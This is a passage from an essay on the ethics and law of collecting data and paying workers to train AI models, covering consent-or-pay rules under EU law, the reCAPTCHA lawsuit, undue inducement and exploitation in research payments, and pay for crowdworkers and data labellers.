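An employer may dismiss people who refuse to do their work, and Kiener treats "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" as a legitimate proposal. The dispute is therefore whether these duties include producing training data. The employer can say that it already owns the code and documents its staff write, and may use them to train new colleagues. That is a fair argument about finished work, but keystroke logs also capture hesitations, mistakes and anything private that someone types at their desk, and a programmer hired to write software did not obviously agree to train a substitute. An applicant who hears about the recording at the interview can ask for more money or go elsewhere, which is harder for a current employee with a mortgage and perhaps a visa that depends on the job.

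A right to ask for an exemption helps only people who dare to use it. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a New Jersey lawsuit alleging that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired a remote worker after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. The software was for monitoring, not for training a model, but the allegations illustrate why an employee may be afraid to object. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, Bussewitz (2026) quotes Wilneida Negrón of the nonprofit Coworker as saying that workers with the least power are often "testing grounds" for the more intrusive kinds of data collection. It is much harder for these workers to use an exemption form than for an engineer with other job offers.

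### The case for access conditions

The argument from fair exchange has four premises, and each of them runs into some difficulty.

1. *A provider may decline to offer a service at all.* This is true of a new chatbot. It is not true of wages that someone has already earned, and it is doubtful for a service that people need in order to work or to keep in touch with others.

2. *A provider that may refuse outright may also set conditions.* This often holds, but not always. Kiener mentions a person who threatens to report someone's crimes unless they enrol in a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes is permissible, but using the report as leverage isn't. A chatbot company can answer that its condition is at least relevant, because training on chats improves the chatbot.

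3. *People who accept the deal prefer it to going without.* Wolmarans and Voorhoeve review evidence that people underrate the other costs of anything with a price of zero, overrate benefits that arrive immediately and tend to leave default settings alone. But they reject the obvious remedy. If companies had to make sure that every user understood the consequences, the burden would fall hardest on people with less education, and some of them would lose access to services that do them good.

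4. *A deal that both sides prefer is permissible if it harms nobody else.* Data about one person reveals things about others, so this condition often fails. On the other hand, outsiders can benefit too, as when health authorities use people's searches to track flu.

### The case against bundling

Critics of access conditions object mainly to bundling, which means offering a service only to people who consent to some other use of their data. Their argument also has four steps.

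1. *Using a service and letting the company use one's data for something else are separate decisions.* Defenders reply that most products are bundles, and that nobody objects when a phone comes with a camera. But the owner can ignore the camera, whereas the user can't ignore the data collection.

2. *When a company ties them together, agreement shows only that people want the service.* Defenders point out that paying $10 for a book also shows only that the buyer wants the book more than the money. The difference is that buyers know roughly what $10 is worth to them, and hardly anyone knows what a company will be able to infer from five years of chats.

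3. *People who refuse lose the service for a reason that has nothing to do with providing it.* Here the defenders have their best reply, which is that someone has to pay for the servers. If data can't pay, users may have to, and those with the least money will be the first to go without. Critics answer that a company can also earn money from advertising that uses little or no personal data. That works better for a search page than for a company whose product is the model it trains.

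4. *A company with little competition can make refusal as unattractive as it likes.* Strausz (2025), in *Consumer Consent Regulation*, shows this with an economic model in which a seller can use data to work out what each customer would pay.

For example, suppose a product costs nothing to make, and customers value it at anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly. Without data, the seller's best price is $50. Half the customers buy, the seller earns an average of $25 per customer, and customers gain an average of $12.50. With data, the seller charges each person what the product is worth to them, earns an average of $50 per customer, and leaves customers with no gain.

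A law that requires consent does not help by itself, because the seller can refuse to serve anyone who withholds it. Customers then lose nothing by agreeing, and the result is the same as with no law. If the law also lets refusers buy at $50, customers who value the product at more than that refuse and pay $50, and the rest consent. Customers as a whole gain $12.50 again, and the seller still earns $37.50, more than it did without data. So the law has to regulate the terms offered to people who refuse. Strausz argues that requiring "reasonable" terms may not be enough. A seller that takes each refusal as a sign that the customer values the product highly can call $100 a reasonable price.

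Some critics would object even to a fair price. An opinion piece in The Media Leader compares the exchange to a hotel giving a discount to guests who promise not to post bad reviews. The comparison is a good reason to think that some rights should not be for sale, but people sell their time and the use of their photographs every day. Critics would still need to show that chat data is more like free speech than like time or photographs. The fair-exchange argument is strongest for a new service with many rivals, while the bundling argument is strongest for an established one that people can't easily leave.

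### Three tests for an access condition

The disagreement suggests three tests that neither side has much reason to reject.

Data is necessary only if the service can't do what the person asked without it. A courier needs an address to deliver a parcel, so refusing to deliver without one doesn't punish the customer. Necessity has to be judged against the person's request because if "necessary" could mean "useful for the company's finances", every profitable use of data would qualify.

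Wertheimer's second requirement for coercion leads to the test of a real alternative, which is whether the person can get something close to what they want without giving the data or suffering undue hardship. Another chatbot may well be a real alternative, but another social network isn't one if none of the person's friends use it.

Under the no-penalty test, people who refuse to share data must be as well off as if the company had never asked. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month, or $15 for users who share their chats. If the price was already $20, sharers are getting a discount, but if it was $15 until the company introduced the choice, everyone else is paying a $5 penalty. The price list is the same in both cases, so a regulator can't apply the test from the price list alone and also has to know what the company charged before, or would have charged otherwise.

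Legal writers make a similar distinction. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the scholar Eleni Kosta, who says that consent remains valid under "positive pressure" but that "any kind of negative pressure" makes it invalid. California instead tries to limit the size of the incentive. As Strausz explains, its privacy law lets a business charge people different prices if the difference is reasonably related to the value of their data to the business. If a user's chats are worth $1 a month to the company, a $5 difference in the monthly price would be hard to justify.

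### How European law treats access conditions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, requires consent to be freely given. Under Article 7(4), anyone assessing consent must take "utmost account" of whether a service depends on agreeing to data processing that it doesn't need. Recital 43, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the law, is stricter: consent is presumed not to be free in that situation, or when people can't agree to different uses of their data separately where that would be appropriate.

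According to the regulators' guidance in *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024), Article 7(4) does not apply to data that a contract really requires, and a company must be able to show that people can refuse without suffering for it. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) describes a well-known application from 2020. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, said that websites can't get valid consent by shutting out everyone who declines tracking cookies.

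On 4 July 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which concerned a German order against Facebook's practice of combining users' data from other sites and apps with their accounts. The Court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is a factor in judging whether the consent is free. The company must offer people who refuse unnecessary processing an equivalent service without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

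Meta introduced a paid, ad-free version of Facebook and Instagram in 2023, according to Fish (2025) in *Data Portability Can Restore Real Consumer Choice Between ‘Consent or Pay’ Offerings*. Users could consent to personalised advertising, pay or leave.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay*, adopted on 17 April 2024, concluded that large platforms will in most cases fail to get valid consent if they only let people choose between paying a fee and accepting behavioural advertising, which selects adverts by tracking what people do. The EDPB advises platforms to consider also offering a free version without such advertising. Any fee must be low enough to leave people a genuine choice. The EDPB also warns that people who neither consent nor pay may be harmed by losing a service that is important to their social or professional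 life, especially if all their contacts use it.

The EDPB's reasoning covers all three tests, though in different words. The board treats unnecessary processing as a problem of "conditionality", asks for an "equivalent alternative" and looks for "detriment" to people who refuse. It also rejects part of the fair-exchange argument, because it holds that personal data is not a commodity to trade. But it doesn't ban fees, so its position doesn't fully match either side of the philosophical debate. The opinion is non-binding, as the law firm Hunton notes in *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models*.

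Meta added a free option with "less personalized ads" in November 2024. In April 2025, the European Commission fined the company €200 million for the choice it had offered users between March and November 2024. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms. The law requires these platforms to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to users who don't consent to combining their data. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would give EU users a new choice from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less for more limited personalisation.

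It is unclear how much of this applies to AI training. The EDPB opinion covers only behavioural advertising by large platforms, and a chatbot has weaker network effects than Facebook because it works just as well if a user's friends use a different one. Consent is only one of the legal grounds the GDPR recognises. A company that relies on "legitimate interests" to train on data doesn't need users' consent, so Article 7(4) doesn't apply, but the company must still weigh its interests against those of users and let them object.

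### reCAPTCHA and the value of a few seconds

American law is more tolerant of take-it-or-leave-it terms. According to the legal scholar Richards, they are generally valid if the company gives notice of them, even deep inside a privacy policy. A lawsuit over Google's reCAPTCHA tested whether people who unknowingly do useful work for a company have any claim to payment.

A CAPTCHA asks website visitors to type distorted words to show that they are human. According to the complaint, reCAPTCHA sometimes showed two words. Google knew the first and used it as the security check. The second was a word that Google's software couldn't read in a scanned book, newspaper or photograph, and Google showed it to several people until their answers agreed. Crowdsourcing requesters use much the same method when they mix test questions with real ones and compare workers' labels, but the people who solved reCAPTCHAs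 weren't paid. Google used some of the transcriptions in its own products and sold others to clients such as the New York Times.

Gabriela Rojas-Lozano had to complete a two-word prompt to open a Gmail account in 2014, and she sued Google on behalf of herself and other users. In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (2016), a federal court in California dismissed the case on 3 February without letting her amend her complaint. The court found she had not shown that knowing Google profited from the second word would have changed anyone's mind about opening a free email account. Her lawyer admitted not having asked her whether it would have changed hers. The court added that Google's profit did not amount to a loss for her, and that it knew of no law entitling a non-employee to wages for typing one word. It also decided that reCAPTCHA was neither a "good" nor a "service" under the consumer statute she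 relied on. The legal blog post *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016) calls this odd, because those two categories normally cover everything a business provides.

The court's instinct about coercion seems right, because a few seconds of typing is far below any sensible threshold and nobody has a right to a Gmail account. But requiring the second word still fails the test of necessity, because that word had no security purpose. The prompt also misled people about half of their typing by describing it all as "necessary to prevent automated signups".

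The court also counted only one person's time. If 100 million people each spend five seconds on a second word, they do about 139,000 hours of work. Whether that matters depends on who gains. The court noted that many of the same people use Google Books and Google Maps for free. A sentence such as "the second word helps us digitise books" would have let them decide whether they minded.

### Defaults and discounts for chat data

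Most people who supply training data to an assistant do so by leaving a default setting unchanged, without facing an explicit threat or offer. In 2025, OpenAI trained on chats from ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans unless users opted out. It did not train by default on data from business customers. When OpenAI introduced the opt-out in April 2023, turning off training also turned off chat history. Saving chat history doesn't require training on it, so this was a penalty for refusing. OpenAI separated the two settings in 2024.

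In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms and began asking users of Claude's free and personal paid plans whether it could train on their ordinary chats, which it had not previously done by default. Users who had not decided by 8 October had to choose before they could continue. They could say no and keep the service, so access depended only on answering the question. But the switch allowing training was already on in the pop-up, and people who clicked "Accept" without noticing it agreed to training and to having Anthropic keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Because defaults strongly influence people, a pop-up with two equal buttons would have given better evidence of what users wanted.

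Developers who build software on top of these models have had more explicit bargains. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API allowed it to use prompts from unpaid use, but not paid use, to improve its products. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, it applied the stricter paid terms to unpaid use too, which suggests that free access there didn't depend on the data. In 2025, OpenAI gave some API customers free daily usage if they agreed to share their inputs and outputs. Since those who declined could continue at the ordinary price, this looks like a real discount. However, the developer who gets the discount is often sharing prompts that other people typed, such as students using a homework helper.

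## Pay that is too low or too high

A company offers $40 for a ten-minute recording of someone's face and voice, which it will use to train a model. The person usually earns $2.50 an hour labelling pictures, so $40 is as much as they make in 16 hours. One critic says the payment is too low, because the company can go on using the recording for years. Another says it is too high, because someone short of money may not stop to think about what a company could do with a copy of their voice. Both may be right, because the first is comparing the $40 with what the recording is worth and what the person gives up, while the second is comparing it with the rest of the person's income.

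Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which is possible even when they consent and gain. Undue inducement means offering a reward so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement of serious risks. Neither is coercion, because coercion requires a threat, and anyone who ignores the company's offer is as well off as before. Most of the debate comes from medical research, where ethics boards (committees that approve studies on people) decide what sponsors may pay. The philosopher Douglas MacKay writes in IDR's *Why we need to pay research participants* (2022) that many American board members think paying people who have no reasonable alternative coerces them. MacKay replies that a cancer patient may have no reasonable alternative to chemotherapy and still validly consent to it.

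### Unfair deals that benefit both sides

Alan Wertheimer argued in a 1996 book that exploitation need not leave anyone worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains his view with the case of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is much better off than if the seller had never come along, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price. So we need some idea of a fair price before we can call the sale exploitative.

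Requiring an equal split of the gains would raise pay for some labelling tasks, but it gives an absurd result in the desert. Suppose a requester pays 50 cents for a labelling task that takes 12 minutes, or $2.50 an hour. The finished task is worth $3 to the requester, and the worker's next best use of the time is worth 40 cents. The deal creates a gain of $2.60, of which the requester gets $2.50 and the worker gets 10 cents. An equal split would set the pay at $1.70, or $8.50 an hour. In the desert, if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gain, so the same rule implies that she is exploiting the seller.

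Wertheimer instead asks what the price would be in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. Water would cost a dollar or two. The result for the labelling task is less clear. If many requesters competed for workers who knew how long the task took, and the going rate was still $2.50 an hour, it would not be exploitation by his test, however hard it is to live on. He accepts that a price can pass the test and still be unjust. Real platforms fall short of this ideal market, since workers often can't tell how long a task will take or how often a requester refuses to pay.

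Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder think that people who profit from others in need must make sure that the deal meets their basic needs. This explains why $2.50 an hour looks bad even if it is the market rate, but it is hard to apply to a single task. Nobody can live on one payment of 50 cents or $5, and we don't expect someone who buys one apple to support the seller for a day. Hillel Steiner would instead ask whether the worker accepts so little because of an earlier injustice. Benjamin Ferguson adds that a requester exploits a worker only if the requester believes, or is at fault for not believing, that the gain wrongs the worker. By that standard, a requester who honestly expected the task to take five minutes underpays people but doesn't exploit them, at least until workers complain that it takes longer.

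### The non-worseness argument

A requester accused of exploitation can point out that the workers would have earned even less if it had posted nothing. Wertheimer set out this defence, though he did not accept it. Applied to the labelling task, it goes like this:

1. The requester has a right not to post the task at all.
2. Workers who take it for 50 cents agree freely and gain from it, and it harms nobody else.
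3. If posting nothing is permissible and posting the task at 50 cents is wrong, the requester ought to post nothing rather than post it at 50 cents.
4. But it isn't true that the requester ought to post nothing, because the workers would rather have the task.

It follows that posting the task at 50 cents isn't wrong.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has defended this reasoning in the debate about sweatshops. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) traces how the defence developed. Most people in rich countries do nothing for poor workers abroad, so Zwolinski asks why an employer who does them some good should owe them more than everyone else does. One answer is that dealing with people creates new duties towards them. Zwolinski and Benjamin Powell reply that workers can waive those duties if they would rather have the job without them than have no job.

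Faraci thinks the argument confuses what employers should do with what everyone else should do. An employer may wrong its workers by paying them unfairly, even though outsiders may have good reason to avoid doing anything that would eliminate the jobs. A person can make everyone better off and still have acted unfairly.

Other critics reject a particular premise, as Joe Horton does in a case discussed in Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, which comes to about 63 cents an hour. Horton denies that you may walk away. Bob's labour is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could give him shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even. Since it is wrong to refuse to save someone's sight when it would cost you nothing, he concludes that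 both refusing to deal and exploiting Bob are wrong.

Muñoz objects that breaking even isn't always possible, and rejects the third premise instead. Suppose a building is about to fall on two children. You can save one or both, and either rescue will crush your arms. You are allowed to save neither, because nobody has to make such a sacrifice. But if you do rescue someone, saving only one child is wrong, even though it is better than saving neither. Similarly, a requester's right to keep its money doesn't imply a right to offer it on any terms.

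The second premise is often the weakest for crowdwork. If the requester advertises the 12-minute task as taking five minutes, workers think they are accepting $6 an hour, so they haven't freely agreed to the $2.50 an hour they actually earn.

The requester can also usually pay more per task and buy fewer tasks. Suppose a requester has $600, and the platform adds a 20% fee to whatever workers get. At 50 cents per 12-minute task, it can buy 1,000 tasks. At $1.45, which matches the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, it can buy 344. Workers as a group get about $500 either way, but they work 69 hours for it instead of 200. Some workers miss out, and the requester gets fewer labels. The non-worseness argument is more convincing if the requester would otherwise cancel the project or have a language model do the labelling. Even then, it is a better argument against banning low-paid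 tasks than for offering them.

### When a payment is too attractive

The Belmont Report of 1979, which set out the ethical principles for American research on people, distinguishes coercion from undue influence. Undue influence involves offering an excessive or improper reward to get someone to comply. The report also says that an ordinary reward may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable, but it doesn't say how much is excessive.

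The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel later proposed four conditions, all of which an undue inducement must meet:

1. Someone offers a person something valuable for doing something.
2. The offer is so large that it is irresistible in the circumstances.
3. It leads the person to show poor judgement about an important decision.
4. That poor judgement exposes them to a serious risk of harm.

The fourth condition matters most in practice. An ethics board should already have rejected any study with unreasonable risks, so Emanuel concludes that a large payment for joining an approved study can't be an undue inducement. If the board approves a dangerous study, the board is at fault, and lowering the payment would not make the study safer.

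This reasoning does not transfer easily to commercial AI work, because most labelling projects never go before an ethics board. Suppose a company offers $20 for 12 minutes of labelling videos of extreme violence. Someone with a history of trauma might accept against their better judgement, and no independent reviewer has checked whether the task is reasonable for anyone. Blurring the videos, limiting how many each person sees and letting people stop would do more good than cutting the pay to $2.

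Gelinas, Largent and colleagues (2018), in *A Framework for Ethical Payment to Research Participants*, divide payments by purpose. Reimbursement covers expenses, compensation pays for time and burdens, and an incentive is whatever a sponsor adds to attract people. As IDR explains, they would set compensation at the rate paid for similarly burdensome unskilled work. Suppose the person who records their voice for $40 spends $4 on the bus and half an hour on the whole trip. At $15 an hour, $4 is reimbursement, $7.50 is compensation and the remaining $28.50 is an incentive.

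The division suggests answering both complaints by guaranteeing the compensation and limiting the incentive. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, suggest a provisional limit of €100 on incentives for joining a clinical trial. They accept that money rarely blinds people to risk. They worry more about someone who distrusts the researchers and doesn't want to take part but can't afford to say no. That person may fully understand the risks and still not be acting voluntarily. Larger incentives might also shift more of the burden of research onto poor people, who already make up most of the healthy volunteers. Al and colleagues argue that a low limit doesn't exploit anyone, because people are entitled to fair compensation but not to an incentive.

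Their critics compare trials with jobs, which most people also do for the money. Al and colleagues reply that trials intervene on people's bodies, so consent must meet a higher standard. That reply is weak for labelling traffic pictures but stronger for selling a face scan, because people can't replace their face if the scan leaks. Their approach also depends on pricing the burden correctly. If losing control of one's voice is a burden, most of the $28.50 may be compensation after all, and the wage for unskilled work can't be used to calculate how much.

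### Does money blunt attention to risk?

Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021) tested these worries in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, which studied patients deciding whether to join one of two real trials. One trial compared ways to help people stop smoking, and the other tried to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned 654 people in the smoking trial and 642 in the walking trial to different payments for taking part. The table shows how many agreed to join.

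| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

Money more than doubled the share of patients who joined the smoking trial and had no clear effect on enrolment in the walking trial. But a rise in consent doesn't show that anyone's judgement suffered. If money makes people give less weight to risk, those who think a trial is dangerous should be less put off when the payment is larger. Halpern and colleagues asked patients to rate the risk on a ten-point scale, and found no evidence that the ratings had less influence on their decisions as the payment rose. Larger payments also didn't change how long people spent reading about the risks, how well they understood the trial or how coerced they felt. Poorer patients did not respond more strongly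 to the money than richer ones.

To show that an effect is absent, researchers first have to decide how large an effect they would still consider harmless. Halpern and colleagues set their limit at an odds ratio of 2.0. In *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) illustrate what this limit allows. Suppose that without payment, 40% of people join a trial if they think the risk is low and 25% join if they think it is high, while with payment 40% join in both cases. The payment would barely count as undue inducement. If 26% of people joined without payment when they thought the risk was high, it would not count. They argue that how much influence is too much is an ethical question that can't be answered with statistics.

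The criticism is fair, but a limit much stricter than 2.0 would have given the same result on undue inducement. The upper confidence limits were 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial. In the example from Ngo and colleagues, a ratio of 1.15 would correspond to a fall from 40% to about 37%. Their other objection is harder to answer. Many ethicists define undue inducement as a distorted perception of risk, but the main test measured how much perceived risk affected the decision. Both trials were also fairly safe, and $500 for a patient is not the same as a month's income for someone who lives on such payments.

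Payment may even make a trial's participants more representative. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that incentives were associated with a smaller enrolment gap between Black and White patients.

*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) used a task that people were more likely to regret. Ambuehl offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mole crickets and silkworm pupae. Before deciding, they could choose a video of reasons to eat insects or one of reasons not to. The higher payment raised the share who chose the encouraging video from 81% to 89%, which looks like the bias that ethicists fear.

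After deciding, the students had to look at the insects, touch them and name the lowest price at which they would eat them. A student who had agreed to $30 and now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of decisions at $3 were such mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. When Ambuehl adjusted for the possibility that the payment or the video had influenced the prices people named, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains. Allowing the deal at $3 but forbidding it at $30 was still never the best option, however heavily he weighted the losses. A second experiment, in which 406 people could accept between €20 and €80 to risk losing €100, led to the same conclusion.

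The choice of video may not have been irrational either. Someone who would need $45 to eat a cricket loses $42 by wrongly agreeing to $3, but only $15 by wrongly agreeing to $30. Because higher pay reduces the loss from wrongly agreeing, it makes sense to look for reasons to say yes. The evidence gives little support for capping pay for a short, low-risk task. It is less relevant to selling a voice recording, because the harm might appear years later and nobody can show it to the seller in advance.

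### What crowdworkers earn

In the best-known wage study of crowdwork, Hara and colleagues (2018) followed 2,676 MTurk workers through 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. According to Benbunan-Fich (2023), the median worker earned $3.18 an hour and the mean was $6.19, so a minority earned far more than the rest. These figures exclude the time workers spent looking for tasks, doing work that requesters rejected and starting tasks they did not submit. When Hara and colleagues counted this unpaid time, the median was about $2 an hour.

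The study's data end almost six years before the release of ChatGPT, which has changed both the tasks crowdworkers do and how they do them, so we can't use them to estimate what crowdworkers earn today. The study still shows how much unpaid time matters. Someone who spends three minutes finding the 50-cent task earns $2 an hour from it instead of $2.50.

The case for paying at least the minimum wage is that crowdwork is work. Societies set minimum wages because people who need money will accept less than they should have to, and this is just as true online. Platforms usually treat workers as independent contractors, so minimum wage laws often don't cover them and requesters have to decide whether to pay that much. In 2023, Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, required requesters to pay at least $8 an hour and recommended $10.50, while MTurk let them choose any rate.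 The 12-minute task would have had to pay at least $1.60 on Prolific.

A requester can't tell which workers do these tasks in spare moments and which need the money for rent. Defenders of lower pay say that some people are in the first group and are glad of any money. A minimum rate may leave those people with fewer tasks, but it does not force anyone to work longer hours.

Academic researchers who hire crowdworkers face both complaints at once, because the people they hire are both workers and research subjects. Xia (2024), in *Undue Influence or Exploitation*, interviewed 32 American scholars, ethics-board directors and board analysts, and found a dilemma between paying fairly and avoiding undue influence, as well as disagreement about whether pay counts as a benefit of taking part. Boards approve studies by weighing risks against benefits. Counting pay as a benefit would let a sponsor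 justify almost any risk by paying enough, but excluding it means the board must ignore most workers' main reason for taking part. A board could avoid the problem by judging the risks as if nobody were being paid, and then asking separately whether the pay is fair.

### Paying people who leave early

American research rules let people leave a study whenever they like, with no penalty and without losing anything they already have a right to. On MTurk, workers normally get paid only if they finish and submit a completion code. This breaks the rule if they earn their pay minute by minute, because the researcher is then withholding wages from anyone who leaves early, but not if they earn it only by finishing.

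Benbunan-Fich argues against paying people who choose to leave a study early, if the study pays fairly and describes itself accurately. An incomplete survey is usually useless, and in some MTurk studies 20% to 30% of participants drop out. Each way of paying people who drop out can also be abused. A flat fee attracts people who consent and then quit at once. Payment by the minute rewards people who leave the page open and do nothing. Payment by progress is fairer, but the researcher has to divide the survey into stages, and people can click through them without thinking.

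The argument for partial payment is that without it, workers have a stronger financial reason to stay the closer they get to the end of a task. Suppose the 12-minute task pays $1.45 only on completion, and a worker finds it upsetting after nine minutes. Leaving then earns nothing, while staying three more minutes earns $1.45, a rate of $29 an hour.

Paying people for the part of a task they complete adds modestly to the cost. If a quarter of the people who start leave halfway through and each gets half the fee, the wage bill is a sixth higher than if the requester paid only those who finish. A requester can also split a long task into several short ones and pay for each.

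Universities give researchers little guidance on paying crowdworkers. Benbunan-Fich checked the websites of 146 leading American research universities and found that only 24 had material on crowdworkers and 13 stated conditions for payment. Of those 13, 11 warned that poor work might go unpaid. The University of Notre Dame's template let researchers choose between no payment and partial payment for people who leave a study.

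The argument against paying people who leave early is much weaker for AI training data than for surveys. Someone who labels 30 of 50 posts and then leaves has supplied 30 usable labels, and a requester who keeps them should pay for them. The argument is also weaker if the requester described the task badly. If a task was advertised as taking five minutes, a worker who leaves after six has already given more time than the advert asked for.

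### Which country's wages to compare

Suppose a requester in New York, where the minimum wage in 2023 was $15 an hour, pays 50 cents for a 12-minute task to a worker in a country where the minimum is $1 an hour. The worker earns $2.50 an hour, which is two and a half times the local minimum wage and a sixth of New York's.

*The Ethical, Societal, and Global Implications of Crowdsourcing Research* (Du, Babalola and colleagues, 2024) recommends paying at least the minimum wage or a living wage in the worker's own country. This accounts for differences in what the money will buy. But two people who produce identical labels may get very different pay, and requesters have an incentive to move work to wherever wages are lowest. The living wage is the better standard because in some countries the legal minimum is too little to live on.

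Other researchers recommend paying the minimum wage where the requester is. This rule is simple, treats all workers alike and doesn't require anyone to reveal where they live. It is also somewhat arbitrary. In 2023, a requester in Pennsylvania could have met it by paying $1.45 for the 12-minute task, while one in New York would have had to pay $3 for the same work by the same person. A requester who must pay everyone the New York rate may also stop hiring abroad, which would hurt the people the rule is meant to help.

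A living wage where the worker lives is a reasonable minimum, because a worker's needs do not depend on where the requester is based. That minimum leaves open how much more a prosperous company should pay. High pay relative to local wages is not in itself a reason to worry about undue inducement, since labelling traffic pictures for $15 an hour exposes nobody to a serious risk. Offering the same sum for a face scan or for labelling a violent video calls for more caution in a place where it equals two days' wages.

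In 1661, John Locke argued that a merchant may sell corn for more in Dunkirk during a near famine than in Ostend in a normal year, because the price reflects conditions that everyone in the port faces. But the merchant may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. Pay that differs between countries is more like the price of corn, while using software to work out how badly each worker needs money, and lowering the offer to match, is like overcharging the captain.

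## The paid work of training AI models

AI developers rarely hire the people who rate and write their training material. Many buy it from data companies, which recruit the workers, check their work and pay them. Some data companies are outsourcing firms, such as Sama in Kenya, that run offices with managers. Others run platforms where people log in from home and pick up tasks. *Exploitation of Data Workers*, by the American investor coalition ICCR, explains that crowdwork platforms pay workers the client's price minus a fee.

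The chain can be longer than that. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli gives the example of an American company that leaves recruitment to a Chinese platform, which subcontracts it to a Japanese one. Long chains also exist within one country. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, supplies Google with people who rate the answers of its AI models. According to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity, GlobalLogic employs some of these raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. Two people doing the same job can therefore have different employers, and one may get sick pay while the other doesn't. A rater employed by a staffing firm has to ask that firm for a raise, but the firm's budget depends on GlobalLogic, and GlobalLogic's budget depends on Google.

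### What the workers do

Many workers compare AI systems' outputs. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for the outsourcing firm Telus, views results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs. Workers rate chatbot answers in much the same way, and developers use those ratings for RLHF. Other workers write answers for a model to imitate, check the facts in a model's answers, or try to get a model to break its rules.

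Experts also write grading criteria, known as rubrics. Suppose a housing lawyer writes a question from a tenant whose landlord has given ten days' notice. The rubric awards 4 points for stating the correct notice period, 3 for telling the tenant to reply in time and 3 for suggesting legal aid, and deducts 5 for citing a case that doesn't exist. An answer that states the correct notice period and tells the tenant to reply in time, but cites an invented case, scores 2 out of 10. During training, another language model can use the rubric to grade every answer from the model being trained.

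A developer might pay a lawyer hundreds of dollars an hour to write a rubric partly because the rubric can be reused. If it takes two hours to write at $400 an hour and the developer uses it to score 10,000 answers, the lawyer's work costs 8 cents per answer. Paying someone $15 an hour to compare pairs of answers costs $1.25 per comparison if each one takes five minutes.

Some workers have to read or watch disturbing material so that a model can learn to recognise it or refuse to produce it, which protects users.

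### Kenya before and after 2023

In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama to label passages describing sexual abuse, murder and torture so that it could train a filter for its models. Sama's workers in Nairobi took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also covered benefits, managers and offices. The company ended the work early, in 2022. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* also describes workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa earning less than $2 an hour for labelling and generating training data.

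Sama stopped doing content moderation in 2023. Moderators who had reviewed Facebook posts at its Nairobi office sued both Sama and Meta, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial in Kenya despite having no office there. Their claims concern Facebook posts, not Sama's work for OpenAI, but the ruling made it harder for a foreign client to argue that only its local supplier has to answer to the workers.

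Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, shut down in Kenya in March 2024. Some Kenyans now work on other people's accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as people buying, selling and renting out accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for training language models. Kenyans told the reporters that they used accounts registered in Canada or Italy, with software that made them appear to be there. One said the Canadian owner of his account gave him half of its earnings.

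The trade in accounts exists because Outlier pays people according to what is customary in their country. A Kenyan can earn more from a share of the Canadian rate than from the full Kenyan rate, but has no contract with anyone and loses the income if Outlier closes the account. One organiser said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Buyers can also be cheated. One seller took $100 from the reporters for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then demanded another $50 and never handed over the account.

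### Advertised rates and actual earnings

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. These are advertised rates, and most evidence on what people actually earn gives much lower figures.

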